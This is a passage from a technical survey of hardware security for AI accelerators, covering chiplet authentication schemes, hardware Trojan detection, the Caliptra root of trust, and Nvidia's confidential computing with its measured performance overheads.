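An SRAM PUF identifies one die. *Know Time to Die*, by Deric and Holcomb, checks how dies are connected by measuring signal delays on the wires between them. A trusted chiplet has its neighbour send a known pattern through the interposer, then shifts its own clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds to measure when each signal arrives. It compares the arrival times on pairs of wires, so that changes affecting both wires mostly cancel out.

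The researchers tested this on 20 multi-die FPGAs (chips whose circuits users can reprogram) in Amazon's cloud, with 144 pairs of wires on each. Two measurements of the same FPGA differed by 68 picoseconds on average, summed over all the pairs, and by at most 124. Measurements of different FPGAs differed by 848 on average and by at least 686. Someone who swapped a die would have to match the original delays to within picoseconds.

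Heating an FPGA by about 25 °C changed its measurements almost as much as switching to another FPGA would, but a simple correction removed most of the drift. Deric and Holcomb also estimate that a probe touching a wire would slow it by about 4%, enough to detect, but they didn't test this. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) records a patent on the same idea, granted that June.

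### InterPUF: identity from the interposer

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) puts a delay PUF in a reconfigurable interposer, whose switches can change the routes between chiplets after manufacture. Such interposers are still mostly a research topic.

The interposer sends signals along two routes of equal nominal length, and which signal arrives first determines one bit. A 16-by-16 grid of switches would provide 320 to 640 such bits, of which the researchers expect 60–80% to be stable. They want 256 bits, but the low end of their estimate is only 192 (60% of 320).

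The interposer hashes the stable bits into a value, R. During enrolment, each chiplet combines its identifier and secret signature with R, hashes the result and gives the hash to the interposer. This hash is a reference that doesn't reveal the signature, which solves the problem with matching strings.

At each later check, the interposer and the chiplet run a garbled circuit. The interposer supplies R and the stored hash, and the chiplet supplies its identifier and signature. The circuit recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored one and returns the result to the interposer. A substitute chiplet fails because it doesn't have the original's signature. A genuine chiplet moved to another package also fails, because the new interposer has a different R.

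The interposer can also check its own wiring for changes. It starts with two matched routes and speeds up the slower one, switch by switch, until that route's signal arrives first. Hidden circuitry that delays a route changes the number of switches needed, which distinguishes that route from the others.

InterPUF doesn't need a trusted checking chiplet, but it does need a trusted enrolment process and a trusted controller in the interposer. However, its threat model treats the interposer's foundry as untrusted, and the foundry could change the controller to accept everything.

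The supplier is also at risk, because a dishonest interposer could extract the signature. The interposer garbles the circuit, and the chiplet evaluates it and returns labels that it can't read. If the interposer garbled a circuit that outputs the signature, the chiplet would send the signature back without detecting it. Under the threat model, both parties are at least semi-honest, so the signature is safe only from an interposer that follows the protocol.

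The evidence for the PUF comes from simulation. Simulated interposers gave the same response 98.2% of the time when tested again, and responses from different interposers differed in 46.5% of bits, where 50% is ideal. A machine-learning attack trained on 8,000 examples predicted new responses no better than chance. But the researchers programmed the manufacturing variation into the simulator, so the results can't show how much real interposers vary. Deric and Holcomb's measurements on real silicon are much stronger evidence that delays can identify a package.

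### Area, power and time

Tashdid and colleagues evaluated all three schemes on the same five designs. One is NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source deep-learning accelerator. The other four, Ariane, CVA6, OR1200 and one labelled only "RISC-V", are based on general-purpose processors. All five are open-source single-chip designs, although the researchers describe them as system-in-package benchmarks, and the AuthenTree paper cites the same code repository for Ariane and CVA6. The researchers estimated area and power using design software and a 14-nanometre cell library.

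| | SAFE-SiP (64-bit labels) | AuthenTree | InterPUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added area | 1.84–7.92% | 0.48–2.02% | 0.48–2.02% per chiplet, plus 0.05–0.23% for the interposer |
| Added power | 2.37–34.08% | 0.13–1.83% | 0.13–1.83% per chiplet, plus 0.005–0.072% for the interposer |
| Clock | 100 MHz | 1 GHz | 3 GHz |
| Time | 1.92 µs | 0.096 µs for the hash | 5–30 µs (estimate) |

The percentages depend mostly on the size of the host design. SAFE-SiP adds about 4.4 milliwatts to each of the five designs, which is 34% of the small CVA6's power but 2.4% of NVDLA's. That much power would be negligible in a large AI accelerator. AuthenTree's circuit occupies about 7,000 square micrometres and uses about a quarter of a milliwatt. Its advertised power overhead of under 0.5% holds for four of the designs, but the overhead for CVA6 is 1.83%.

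AuthenTree's advertised latency of under 1 microsecond covers only part of the protocol. It is based on the 96 clock cycles a SHA-256 core needs, or 96 nanoseconds at 1 gigahertz. It leaves out any second round of checks and the step where the checkers combine their results, which the paper's timing diagram places after those 96 cycles. The paper also doesn't measure the time to move data between chiplets. Sending a 256-bit hash one bit at a time through a 100-megahertz test interface would alone take 2.56 microseconds.

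InterPUF has a similar discrepancy. Its abstract gives a latency of tens of nanoseconds, which covers the PUF and the hash, but the body of the paper adds 5 to 30 microseconds for sending a garbled circuit of 0.6 to 1 megabyte. Even that circuit size looks low. A standard SHA-256 circuit has about 22,600 AND gates, each taking 32 bytes in the paper's encoding, so one hash needs about 0.7 megabytes. InterPUF's circuit computes at least two hashes, which would need at least 1.4 megabytes. The extra microseconds hardly matter, though, because a server takes far longer to start.

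The area missing from InterPUF's published total matters more. The total, 0.0078 square millimetres for one chiplet, covers only the PUF and the hash core. It omits the area needed to create or evaluate garbled circuits and to perform oblivious transfer.

Tashdid and colleagues report that AuthenTree is 14 times smaller than SAFE-SiP, but the fairer figure is probably about four times, which compares the two as shares of the host design's area. The two papers use the same cell library and list identical baseline power for the five host designs, yet the AuthenTree paper lists each design's area as about 3.7 times smaller. AuthenTree is also 700 times smaller than SECT-HI, but SECT-HI performs a different task, encrypting chip-test data.

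### Would certificates be simpler?

Public-key signatures already avoid the problem these schemes are meant to solve. With an SPDM certificate, the checker has only the chiplet's public key, so a dishonest integrator gains nothing by copying that key.

Public-key circuits can be nearly as small as AuthenTree's, although the usual objection to them is their size. AuthenTree needs 1,740 lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA. Its main example of a public-key scheme is PQC-HI, which uses two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and needs 76,999. But the same comparison lists a version of PQC-HI with only the Kyber algorithm at 1,842. Kyber can authenticate a chiplet by itself. The verifier encrypts a random secret with the chiplet's public key and checks whether the chiplet can recover it. None of the three papers compares its scheme with ordinary elliptic-curve signatures.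 Oblivious transfer normally needs some public-key operations too, so InterPUF may not avoid public-key circuits.

A certificate's weak point is the private key, because anyone who extracts it can make clones that pass the check. PUFs help prevent this. Synopsys, which sells them, offers three levels of protection for chiplets. The simplest uses 0.2 kilobytes of SRAM as a fingerprint. The next derives symmetric keys from the PUF. The strongest uses the PUF to protect the private key behind a manufacturer's certificate.

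That last combination looks like the best choice for an AI accelerator. It uses parts already on the market, and the checker never has a secret it could leak. It doesn't show that the wires between chiplets are untouched, so a delay PUF like Deric and Holcomb's would be a useful addition. The garbled circuits mainly add privacy, since a certificate reveals which individual chiplet is answering, but few suppliers are likely to mind that.

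### A genuine chiplet with a Trojan inside

A chiplet can pass all these checks and still contain a Trojan inserted by its designer, a case Tashdid and colleagues exclude from all three schemes. A Trojan inserted by the foundry can also pass, unless it happens to disturb the signature circuit. Certificates and PUFs have the same limitation.

Testing can miss a Trojan. Chacon and colleagues point out that it requires a reference model or device. If the reference comes from the dishonest supplier, it may contain the same Trojan. The supplier can also design the Trojan to activate only on a rare trigger, such as a particular memory address, that ordinary tests are unlikely to produce.

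*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses one chiplet to examine its neighbours through the power wiring they share. Small circuits on the trusted chiplet draw current at chosen frequencies, and sensors beside them measure how the voltage responds. Added circuitry changes the response even when switched off, so the method can find a dormant Trojan. On a multi-die FPGA, it distinguished between encryption circuits with and without a Trojan on the neighbouring die. It also detected an increase from 129 to 133 in the number of interposer wires in use.

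But the method compares each measurement with an earlier one from a package known to be clean, so it can reveal a later change but would miss a Trojan that was there from the start. The experiments also don't show whether the method could tell a Trojan from the ordinary differences between two packages.

*Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) proposes using functionally diverse chiplets, which doesn't require a clean reference. For example, an integrator could buy chiplets with the same function from two suppliers and compare their outputs. A Trojan that changes a result would make the outputs differ, unless both suppliers had inserted the same one. The comparison would miss a Trojan that leaks data without changing any result.

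Duplicating an accelerator's compute dies would double the cost of its most expensive part. Dies from different suppliers may also round numbers differently, so clean dies would sometimes give different results. Duplication is more practical for small parts with exact outputs, such as the encryption engines. If the integrator doesn't trust a compute die's supplier, limiting the die's memory access from outside, as the NYU interposer does, is a better defence than trying to prove the die is clean.

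## Caliptra: an open root of trust for data-centre chips

A certificate proves a chip's identity only if something on the chip keeps the private key secret and controls what it signs. Caliptra is a free, published design for a circuit block that does this. The block has its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits, and a chip maker can build it into a processor, accelerator or storage controller. The project's specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, gives the block's expected area as less than a square millimetre.

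### Who made it, and which chips contain it

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra within the Open Compute Project. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* dates its announcement to 2022. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, now hosts the code. Anyone may use the design or contribute to it, but the founders keep control. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the four companies make up the technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote.

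Cloud companies buy chips from many makers, and each maker used to design its own root of trust. The Caliptra project's Hot Chips slides (2023) describe the result as many solutions with many deficiencies. Most of these designs were also secret. *SYNFI* (2022) notes that before OpenTitan, the first open-source root-of-trust chip, system builders had to trust the manufacturer's description of what was inside. Open code lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it also helps attackers find them.

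Under the specification, chip makers should use the code unmodified, so a review of it is useful to all of them. Each maker decides the physical layout and how the factory handles secrets, so two chips with identical Caliptra code may protect their keys quite differently.

Public documents are vague about which chips contain Caliptra. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) states that it ships in production but names no chip, and a Microsoft presentation (2025) lists it among Azure's security hardware without naming a processor. Companies that helped found Caliptra don't necessarily use it in their products. Nvidia has its own boot chain for its GPUs, and the root of trust in AMD's MI455X could be a different design. A buyer could check a chip's certificates, because the specification requires the first one to contain the name "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID".

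### One power-on

Since version 2.0, Caliptra can control how the whole chip starts. The specification calls this subsystem mode.

1. **Fixed boot code.** Caliptra is among the first processors on the chip to start. It runs code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. **Device secret.** Caliptra's hardware reads an encrypted random seed from fuses, which are memory cells that the factory can write only once. It decrypts the seed with a key built into its circuits, derives the first identity key and erases the decrypted copy. The boot code can use the identity key but can't read it.
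3. **Signature check.** A management controller on the server board sends Caliptra its firmware. The boot code compares a hash of the maker's public keys with a hash in the fuses and checks that the maker hasn't revoked the key in use. It then checks two parties' signatures on the firmware, the chip maker's and the owner's. The owner might be a cloud company.
4. **Measurement.** The boot code records a hash of the first firmware stage and starts it. That stage measures and starts the second, called the runtime.
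5. **Release of the rest.** Caliptra checks a signed list of the chip's other firmware. It then checks and starts a second controller, which fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to approve each piece.

Caliptra can also block old firmware whose signature is still valid, such as version 7 in the earlier example. Each firmware version carries a security version number, and the boot code rejects firmware whose number is below a counter stored in the fuses. If version 8 has a higher number than version 7, raising the counter to that number blocks version 7 for good. The counter must be able to reach at least 64, and makers are supposed to raise it sparingly. They can also disable the check.

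In the older passive mode, the chip's own boot code loads the firmware and reports most of the measurements to Caliptra. An attacker who controls that code can report a false measurement, and Caliptra will sign it. The specification's threat table lists this attack but gives no mitigation.

### Two firmware versions, two identities

Caliptra derives its keys with a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. Each layer's secret depends on the previous layer's secret and the next layer's measurement:

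next secret = HMAC(previous secret, measurement of the next layer)

HMAC is a keyed hash whose output looks random, and nobody can recover the secret from it. For the first firmware stage, the measurement also includes the chip's security state, such as whether its debug port is open.

A toy version replaces HMAC with multiplication and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose package A starts with the secret 35 and the first firmware stage has the measurement 12. That stage's secret is 35 × 12 mod 97 = 32. Package B starts with 36, so its first stage gets 36 × 12 mod 97 = 44. The runtime's secret then depends on both the package and the version:

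| Package | Runtime firmware | Calculation | Runtime's secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 7, measurement 21 | 32 × 21 mod 97 | 90 |
| A | Version 8, measurement 22 | 32 × 22 mod 97 | 25 |
| B | Version 8, measurement 22 | 44 × 22 mod 97 | 95 |

Each layer generates the next layer's key pair from the new secret. It signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the measurement, and passes on the new secret but not its own. An attacker who takes over version 7 on package A therefore gets 90 but can't compute 25, so the attacker can't sign as version 8. (In the toy version, the attacker could divide 90 by 21 to recover 32. HMAC prevents this.)

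Before a restart that changes the identity, software has to take any data that a customer has locked to the old identity and lock it again for the new one. Caliptra can predict the public key it will have after the restart, but only if its own firmware stays the same.

### Updates without a restart, and a second secret

Caliptra can also replace its runtime while the chip keeps working. Suppose two machines both run version C, but one went from A to C and the other went through B, which had a security hole. Their current measurements are identical. Caliptra therefore also keeps a running record:

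new record = hash(old record, new measurement)

The sequence A, B, C gives a different result from A, C. A customer can replay a log of the updates and check that the result matches the signed record. If B was malicious, it could have altered other measurements in ordinary memory, but it couldn't have removed itself from the record.

Someone in the supply chain may copy the device secret before the chip reaches its owner. The owner can write new random data into the fuses on arrival, and Caliptra mixes it into a second identity, called LDevID, which a thief with only the original secret can't derive. But the owner has to be sure that the new identity comes from the chip they received, since the thief can forge the old identity's approval of it. There are only two slots for the random data, so a second-hand buyer may find both used.

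### Post-quantum signatures

Version 1.0 of the specification appeared in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025. Caliptra originally relied on ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature that a large quantum computer could forge. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. Each certificate now has both signatures, so a customer who checks both is protected from forged certificates unless both algorithms are broken.

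Firmware can use ML-DSA or LMS as its second signature. LMS relies only on hash functions, but each key can sign only a limited number of times, which is 2^15 (32,768) in Caliptra's version. That is plenty for a company signing firmware, but a package that signed one attestation a minute would run out of signatures in 23 days.

ML-DSA has no such limit, but its keys and signatures are much larger. At the strength Caliptra uses, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, compared with 96 bytes each for ECDSA. The keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates therefore take about 36 kilobytes, compared with about 1 kilobyte for ECDSA. The extra size hardly affects a server, but is more of a burden for a small chiplet that has to store and check them.

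Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. ML-KEM protects against attackers who record encrypted traffic now to decrypt it later. Version 2.1 also manages keys for self-encrypting drives. Engineers from Microsoft and NXP were due to present version 2.2, which can load firmware over USB, at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

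### Replacing an algorithm fixed in silicon

A chip maker can revoke a compromised key with a fuse, but it can't replace the algorithm that checks the first firmware signature, because the code for that check is in ROM. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) describes the dedicated circuit on which Caliptra runs ML-DSA and ML-KEM. The ROM code and the circuit both have to last as long as the chip.

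A programmable circuit can be adapted more easily than a fixed one. ZeroRISC (2026), which develops open root-of-trust designs, has released a cryptographic coprocessor that runs both older and post-quantum algorithms as software. A firmware update could add another algorithm for attestation, but it couldn't help with the first signature check, which has to happen before the chip accepts any update.

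Two signatures give an owner time to react if one algorithm fails, but the chip then relies on the other algorithm alone. The owner would eventually have to replace the chip or rely on a newer root of trust elsewhere in the server. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings on cryptographic weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

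### One per package or one per die?

The specification describes a system-on-chip, so an integrator has to decide how to apply it to several dies. The simplest arrangement is to put one Caliptra on the anchor die, which is the package's main die in the UCIe plan. That Caliptra could check and measure the other dies' firmware before they start. But these checks would identify only the firmware, so a counterfeit compute die running genuine firmware would pass.

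Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* calls for an identity bound to every die. Each die could use its small root of trust from the UCIe plan to identify itself to the anchor die over SPDM. The anchor die would record the results in Caliptra. The customer would receive one signed report for the package, but would have to trust the anchor die to report the other dies' results accurately.

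If every die had a full Caliptra, the customer could check each die directly. In a package with twelve logic dies, like the MI455X, the Caliptra blocks would take up at most 12 square millimetres, so area is a minor objection. But the factory would have to install twelve device secrets, and the customer would have to check twelve certificate chains and confirm that all the dies were in the same package.

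If one company makes all the logic dies, one full Caliptra plus a small root of trust on each of the other dies seems to be enough. If the integrator doesn't trust a die's supplier to report through another company's Caliptra, a full Caliptra on that die makes more sense. OpenTitan is an alternative open root of trust that can serve a whole chip or a single chiplet.

Extending Caliptra across dies also creates risks that the single-chip design didn't have. Caliptra uses a label on each bus request to identify the sender, and some commands are open only to privileged senders. A malicious die could forge its label unless the anchor die's link interface set the label instead, as the NYU interposer does. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that require opening the package, so it doesn't cover someone who probes the wires between dies.

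### Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus

Titan and Cerberus are separate chips on the server board. Each sits between the flash memory that stores boot firmware and the processor or controller that reads it. In an AI server they mainly protect the machine around the accelerators.

| | Caliptra | Titan | Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside the processor or accelerator | Server board | Server board, with smaller versions on some components |
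| What it measures | The chip's own firmware and security settings | Boot firmware in the board's flash memory | Boot firmware, plus reports from components that support its protocol |
| What outsiders can inspect | Circuit design and firmware | Very little, since Google keeps the design private | Specification and firmware, but not necessarily the microcontroller's circuits |

A root-of-trust chip on the board can't monitor what the accelerator loads into its own memory. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass such a chip by splicing a device into the flash memory's wiring. The device could send genuine firmware to the root of trust and altered firmware to the accelerator. This attack is much harder when the root of trust is inside the accelerator.

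A board-level chip is still useful because it can restore damaged firmware before the accelerator starts. Azure's architecture has both a platform root of trust and Caliptra. Outsiders can read Caliptra's circuit design, but they can't easily confirm that a foundry built that circuit.

### Published reviews and flaws

Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review Caliptra version 0.9 in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the boot code and both firmware stages. The reviewers found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before publication.

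Between June and August 2026, after the design had grown, the project disclosed five more flaws in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes the most severe, scored 7.2 out of 10, in which a wrongly checked return value let an update to the second controller's firmware skip Caliptra's verification. Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fixed it. In another, the authentication tag on some AES-GCM messages didn't cover the first blocks, so an attacker could change those blocks undetected.

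A flaw in the boot code is more awkward because chips with ROM versions 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 will always have it. When Caliptra updates its firmware without a restart, it checks the new firmware in memory outside its own block and then loads it. An attacker who has taken over the second controller can make Caliptra use memory that the attacker can write to, then swap the firmware between the check and the load. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), attestation still reports the firmware that passed the check. A chip maker can block the attack by protecting the memory that Caliptra can reach.

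MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search for security bugs in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for board-level roots of trust. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as new security bugs, 46 of them in Caliptra. There are fewer distinct bugs, because the team scanned Caliptra's runtime repeatedly and counted repeats. The definition of a security bug also includes missing safeguards that nobody has shown how to exploit. Reviewers disagreed about many of these. On the Caliptra runtime findings that more than one person labelled, pairs of reviewers agreed only 51% of the time.

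The same team counted 34 security bugs in Caliptra's March 2026 core firmware that maintainers fixed later that year. In one, Caliptra recorded a measurement supplied by another component instead of the one it had verified itself. Using the better of two models, the agents found 17 of the 34. A scan of the runtime firmware cost between $8 and $180, which attackers can afford too. Frequent scans and updates should favour the defenders of firmware, but boot code has to be searched for bugs before manufacture.

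### After boot

Even a flawless root of trust reports only what the chip loaded. Suppose a customer checks an accelerator running firmware version 8 and uploads a model. An hour later, an attacker exploits an unknown bug in that version and takes control of the running firmware in memory. Caliptra measured the firmware when it was loaded, before the attack, so the next attestation looks the same as the first.

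Caliptra wouldn't detect the attacker reading the model either. The specification limits it to control tasks and doesn't require it to handle data at full speed, so requests between the compute dies and memory don't pass through it. Restarting the accelerator before each job would remove an attacker whose code exists only in memory, but it wouldn't fix the bug.

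## Nvidia's confidential computing, from one GPU to a rack

Unlike Caliptra, Nvidia's confidential computing system is built to stop a cloud operator from reading an accelerator's memory while a customer's model runs. The system is available on GPUs already in use. Nvidia promises that the operator can neither read nor change the customer's code and data, including model weights, prompts and outputs. It doesn't promise that the service will stay up, since an operator can always cut the power.

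*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks the system should stop, including hostile software on the host, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the PCIe connection between processor and GPU. It leaves out "sophisticated physical attacks".

The protection begins on the host processor. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), and the processor encrypts the VM's memory and blocks the operator's software from accessing it. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Nvidia's system extends the protected area from the VM to the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the VM also controls the GPU. Researchers have found several flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP.

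### One session on an H100

Nvidia publishes little about how the GPU's side works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver to record what it did, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

Suppose a company wants to run a secret model on a rented H100.

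1. **Boot.** A small controller on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor, starts first. Its read-only boot code checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller does too. The driver in the company's VM then sends firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature before this firmware may run.
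2. **Firewall.** The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region that the host can't access. It also hides most of its control registers and disables its debug port and performance counters.
3. **Keys.** The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret over SPDM and derive 44 keys from it. Commands, error reports and bulk data have separate keys.
4. **Attestation.** The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurement records. The signing key depends on a secret in the GPU's fuses and on the firmware's measurements, much as in Caliptra. A program in the VM checks the certificates and asks an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked. It then compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that driver and firmware.
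5. **Release.** Once the processor and GPU have both passed, the company can send the VM the key that decrypts its model. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes this order. The VM then allows programs to run on the GPU.
6. **Transfer.** The VM encrypts the weights and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary host memory that the operator can read. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way in reverse.
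7. **End.** The GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any other memory. Data can leave the region only through a copy engine that encrypts it.

### What the experiments found

Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall by reading the GPU's whole register space from the host, about 4.2 million addresses. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia doesn't document what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

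The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU:

| Route | What the operator could see or change |
|---|---|
| Management commands | The contents were encrypted but the headers weren't. An operator could see when commands were sent, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. |
| Small memory transfers | The data was encrypted, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than ones of 256 bytes or less, so timing revealed something about size. |
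| Memory error reports | The reports were encrypted. A visible counter showed when a new one arrived. |
| Automatic movement of data between processor and GPU memory | One setup channel had unprotected queue pointers, but the GPU checked signatures on the commands themselves. |
| Memory wiping | The commands were signed but readable, and the signal that a wipe had finished was unprotected. |
| CUDA, the software that runs customers' programs | Unknown, because the code is closed. |

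The completion signal is unprotected because SEC2, the engine that does the wiping, can decrypt data but can't encrypt it.

None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts, but both travel over the CUDA route, the one route the researchers couldn't inspect. They saw the CUDA driver collect the right keys and call standard encryption functions. This is good evidence that the driver encrypts the data, but it doesn't show that the driver encrypts everything it should. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. All the tests used a single H100 with 2024 and 2025 drivers, so later versions may behave differently.

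### From a private group of GPUs to a shared fabric

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's GPU-to-GPU connection. In a server, this traffic passes through switches. The links and switches together are called the fabric.

On Hopper, a customer who wants confidential computing on several GPUs has to take an entire group of eight GPUs and four switches, all assigned to one VM in a mode called Protected PCIe. When Nvidia announced the mode's general availability, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. No other customer shares the switches, but someone who tapped an NVLink connection could read the traffic. The arrangement also wastes six GPUs when a customer needs only two.

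The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, so several customers can share the fabric. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the operator can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two confidential VMs at once with two GPUs each, and each VM could see only its own pair. In a two-GPU VM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes a second. These results show that the partitions work in normal use, but Yin and Wang didn't try to break them.

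Vera Rubin, the 2026 generation, extends the protected area to a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Nvidia lists the rack as in full production. In its technical description of the platform, Nvidia lists PCIe, NVLink and NVLink-C2C as encrypted. NVLink-C2C connects processors to GPUs and to each other. All three links run between packages, and Nvidia doesn't list any connection inside a package. VentureBeat's description of the rack as "encrypting every bus" is broader than Nvidia's list.

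### The switches a customer can't check

Sharing the fabric makes customers depend on Fabric Manager, a program the operator runs outside their VMs to set up the switches and decide which GPUs can reach each other. Yin and Wang found that a Blackwell customer could verify the VM, the GPUs and their confidential mode, and could see whether the fabric appeared healthy. But the customer could not link the Fabric Manager software, its settings or the switches' routing tables to the attestation evidence.

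Suppose customers A and B each have two GPUs on the same server. A dishonest operator changes the routing so that some of A's traffic goes towards B's GPUs. A's attestation report looks the same as before because it doesn't cover the routes.

NVLink encryption should limit the damage. If only A's GPUs have the keys, B receives ciphertext it can't read, and A's GPUs should detect any change to the data. The operator could still break the connection or learn how much data A's GPUs exchange. It therefore matters whether Fabric Manager has any influence over the keys, but Yin and Wang don't say. Until Nvidia documents this, a customer with several Blackwell GPUs has to trust the operator more than a customer with one.

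Hopper addressed part of this problem, since attestation in its eight-GPU mode also measures the switches' configuration. This was easier when one customer had all eight GPUs and the routes didn't have to change as other customers came and went.

Nvidia says Vera Rubin customers can verify processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and the running workload. "Firmware" might include the switches' firmware, but Nvidia mentions neither Fabric Manager nor the routing tables in this description, so it doesn't show that the gap is closed. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a VM that customers can attest, and signing the routing tables. Either would be a real improvement, though customers would also need evidence that the switches were using the signed tables.

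### Memory and links inside the package

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia encrypts the HBM in the GPU's package.

Hopper doesn't encrypt the data in its GPU memory. The copy engines decrypt data as it enters the protected region, and the GPU computes on plaintext there. A firewall blocks the host and other devices from accessing that region. Nvidia considers this sufficient because the memory is inside the package, where ordinary probes can't reach it.

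Blackwell probably doesn't encrypt GPU memory either. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink traffic, not memory. Yin and Wang say that HBM is firewalled but not encrypted, though they cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only Hopper.

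Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper, which covers both generations, mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories", but the rest of it describes encryption only for data that enters or leaves the GPU. The phrase doesn't necessarily mean that HBM is encrypted, because Nvidia used almost the same sentence in an earlier white paper about the H100, whose HBM isn't encrypted.

Speed tests can't settle the matter. Yin and Wang measured a memory-heavy task on a B300 at 3,156 gigabytes a second with confidential computing off and 2,879 with it on, a drop of about 9%. A drop that small might come from a fast encryption circuit or from something else.

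Nvidia doesn't include HBM in its list of Vera Rubin's encrypted links or state elsewhere in its description that the memory is encrypted, so customers should assume it isn't.

Nvidia documents the link between compute dies even less. Each Blackwell and Rubin GPU has two compute dies, and Nvidia doesn't say whether it encrypts or authenticates the traffic between them. Encrypting it would add substantial overhead, as the earlier estimate for the B300 showed.

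| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| HBM | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | No encryption documented | No encryption documented |
| Between compute dies | Only one compute die | No encryption documented | No encryption documented |
| Switches in attestation | Yes, in the eight-GPU mode | Not the routing tables or Fabric Manager | Not mentioned |

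Customers therefore have to trust the inside of the package. The link between compute dies adds little to what they already trust, because Nvidia designs both dies. HBM is a bigger concern because outside companies make it. A tampered memory stack would hold the weights in plaintext, and the firewall wouldn't protect them because it only stops requests from outside the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model also excludes anyone who opens the package to probe its internal links or memory.

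### Why transfers slow down more than computation

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's calculations because they run on plaintext. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 1,574 trillion operations a second with confidential computing off and 1,570 with it on. Copying data from the VM to the GPU slowed much more, from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second.

Most of this loss comes from the bounce buffer, because the host processor has to encrypt everything in software before the GPU can fetch it. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core does this work for each GPU at a time, and that adding threads didn't help. Yin and Wang got up to 34 gigabytes a second by running several processes, each with its own connection to the GPU, but setting up those connections takes seconds.

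Sending commands to the GPU also takes longer with confidential computing. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds to start one GPU operation without it and 15.7 microseconds with it. A language model may need about 180 such operations for each step of text generation. In a test program with that many operations per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled all the operations into a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

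The largest slowdowns came from software that overlaps copying with computation. An inference server normally copies the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next ones. With confidential computing on, the program has to wait for each copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. This reduced the speed of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by up to 39% on one B200. Moving the wait to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential computing.

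Yin and Wang tried the simpler fix of turning off the overlapping, using the larger Qwen3.6-27B on a B300. Output rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. That is still 9% less than the 4,522 tokens a second from an unprotected server, which would normally leave overlapping on. They emphasise that it is within about 1% of an unprotected server with overlapping also turned off.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds further overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 11–18% and made small writes about four times slower. For a language model, the average overhead per token is lower when answers are longer, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and much less for each token they generate.

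The table gives the loss of speed in some typical tests. Except for training, the language-model rows measure tokens per second.
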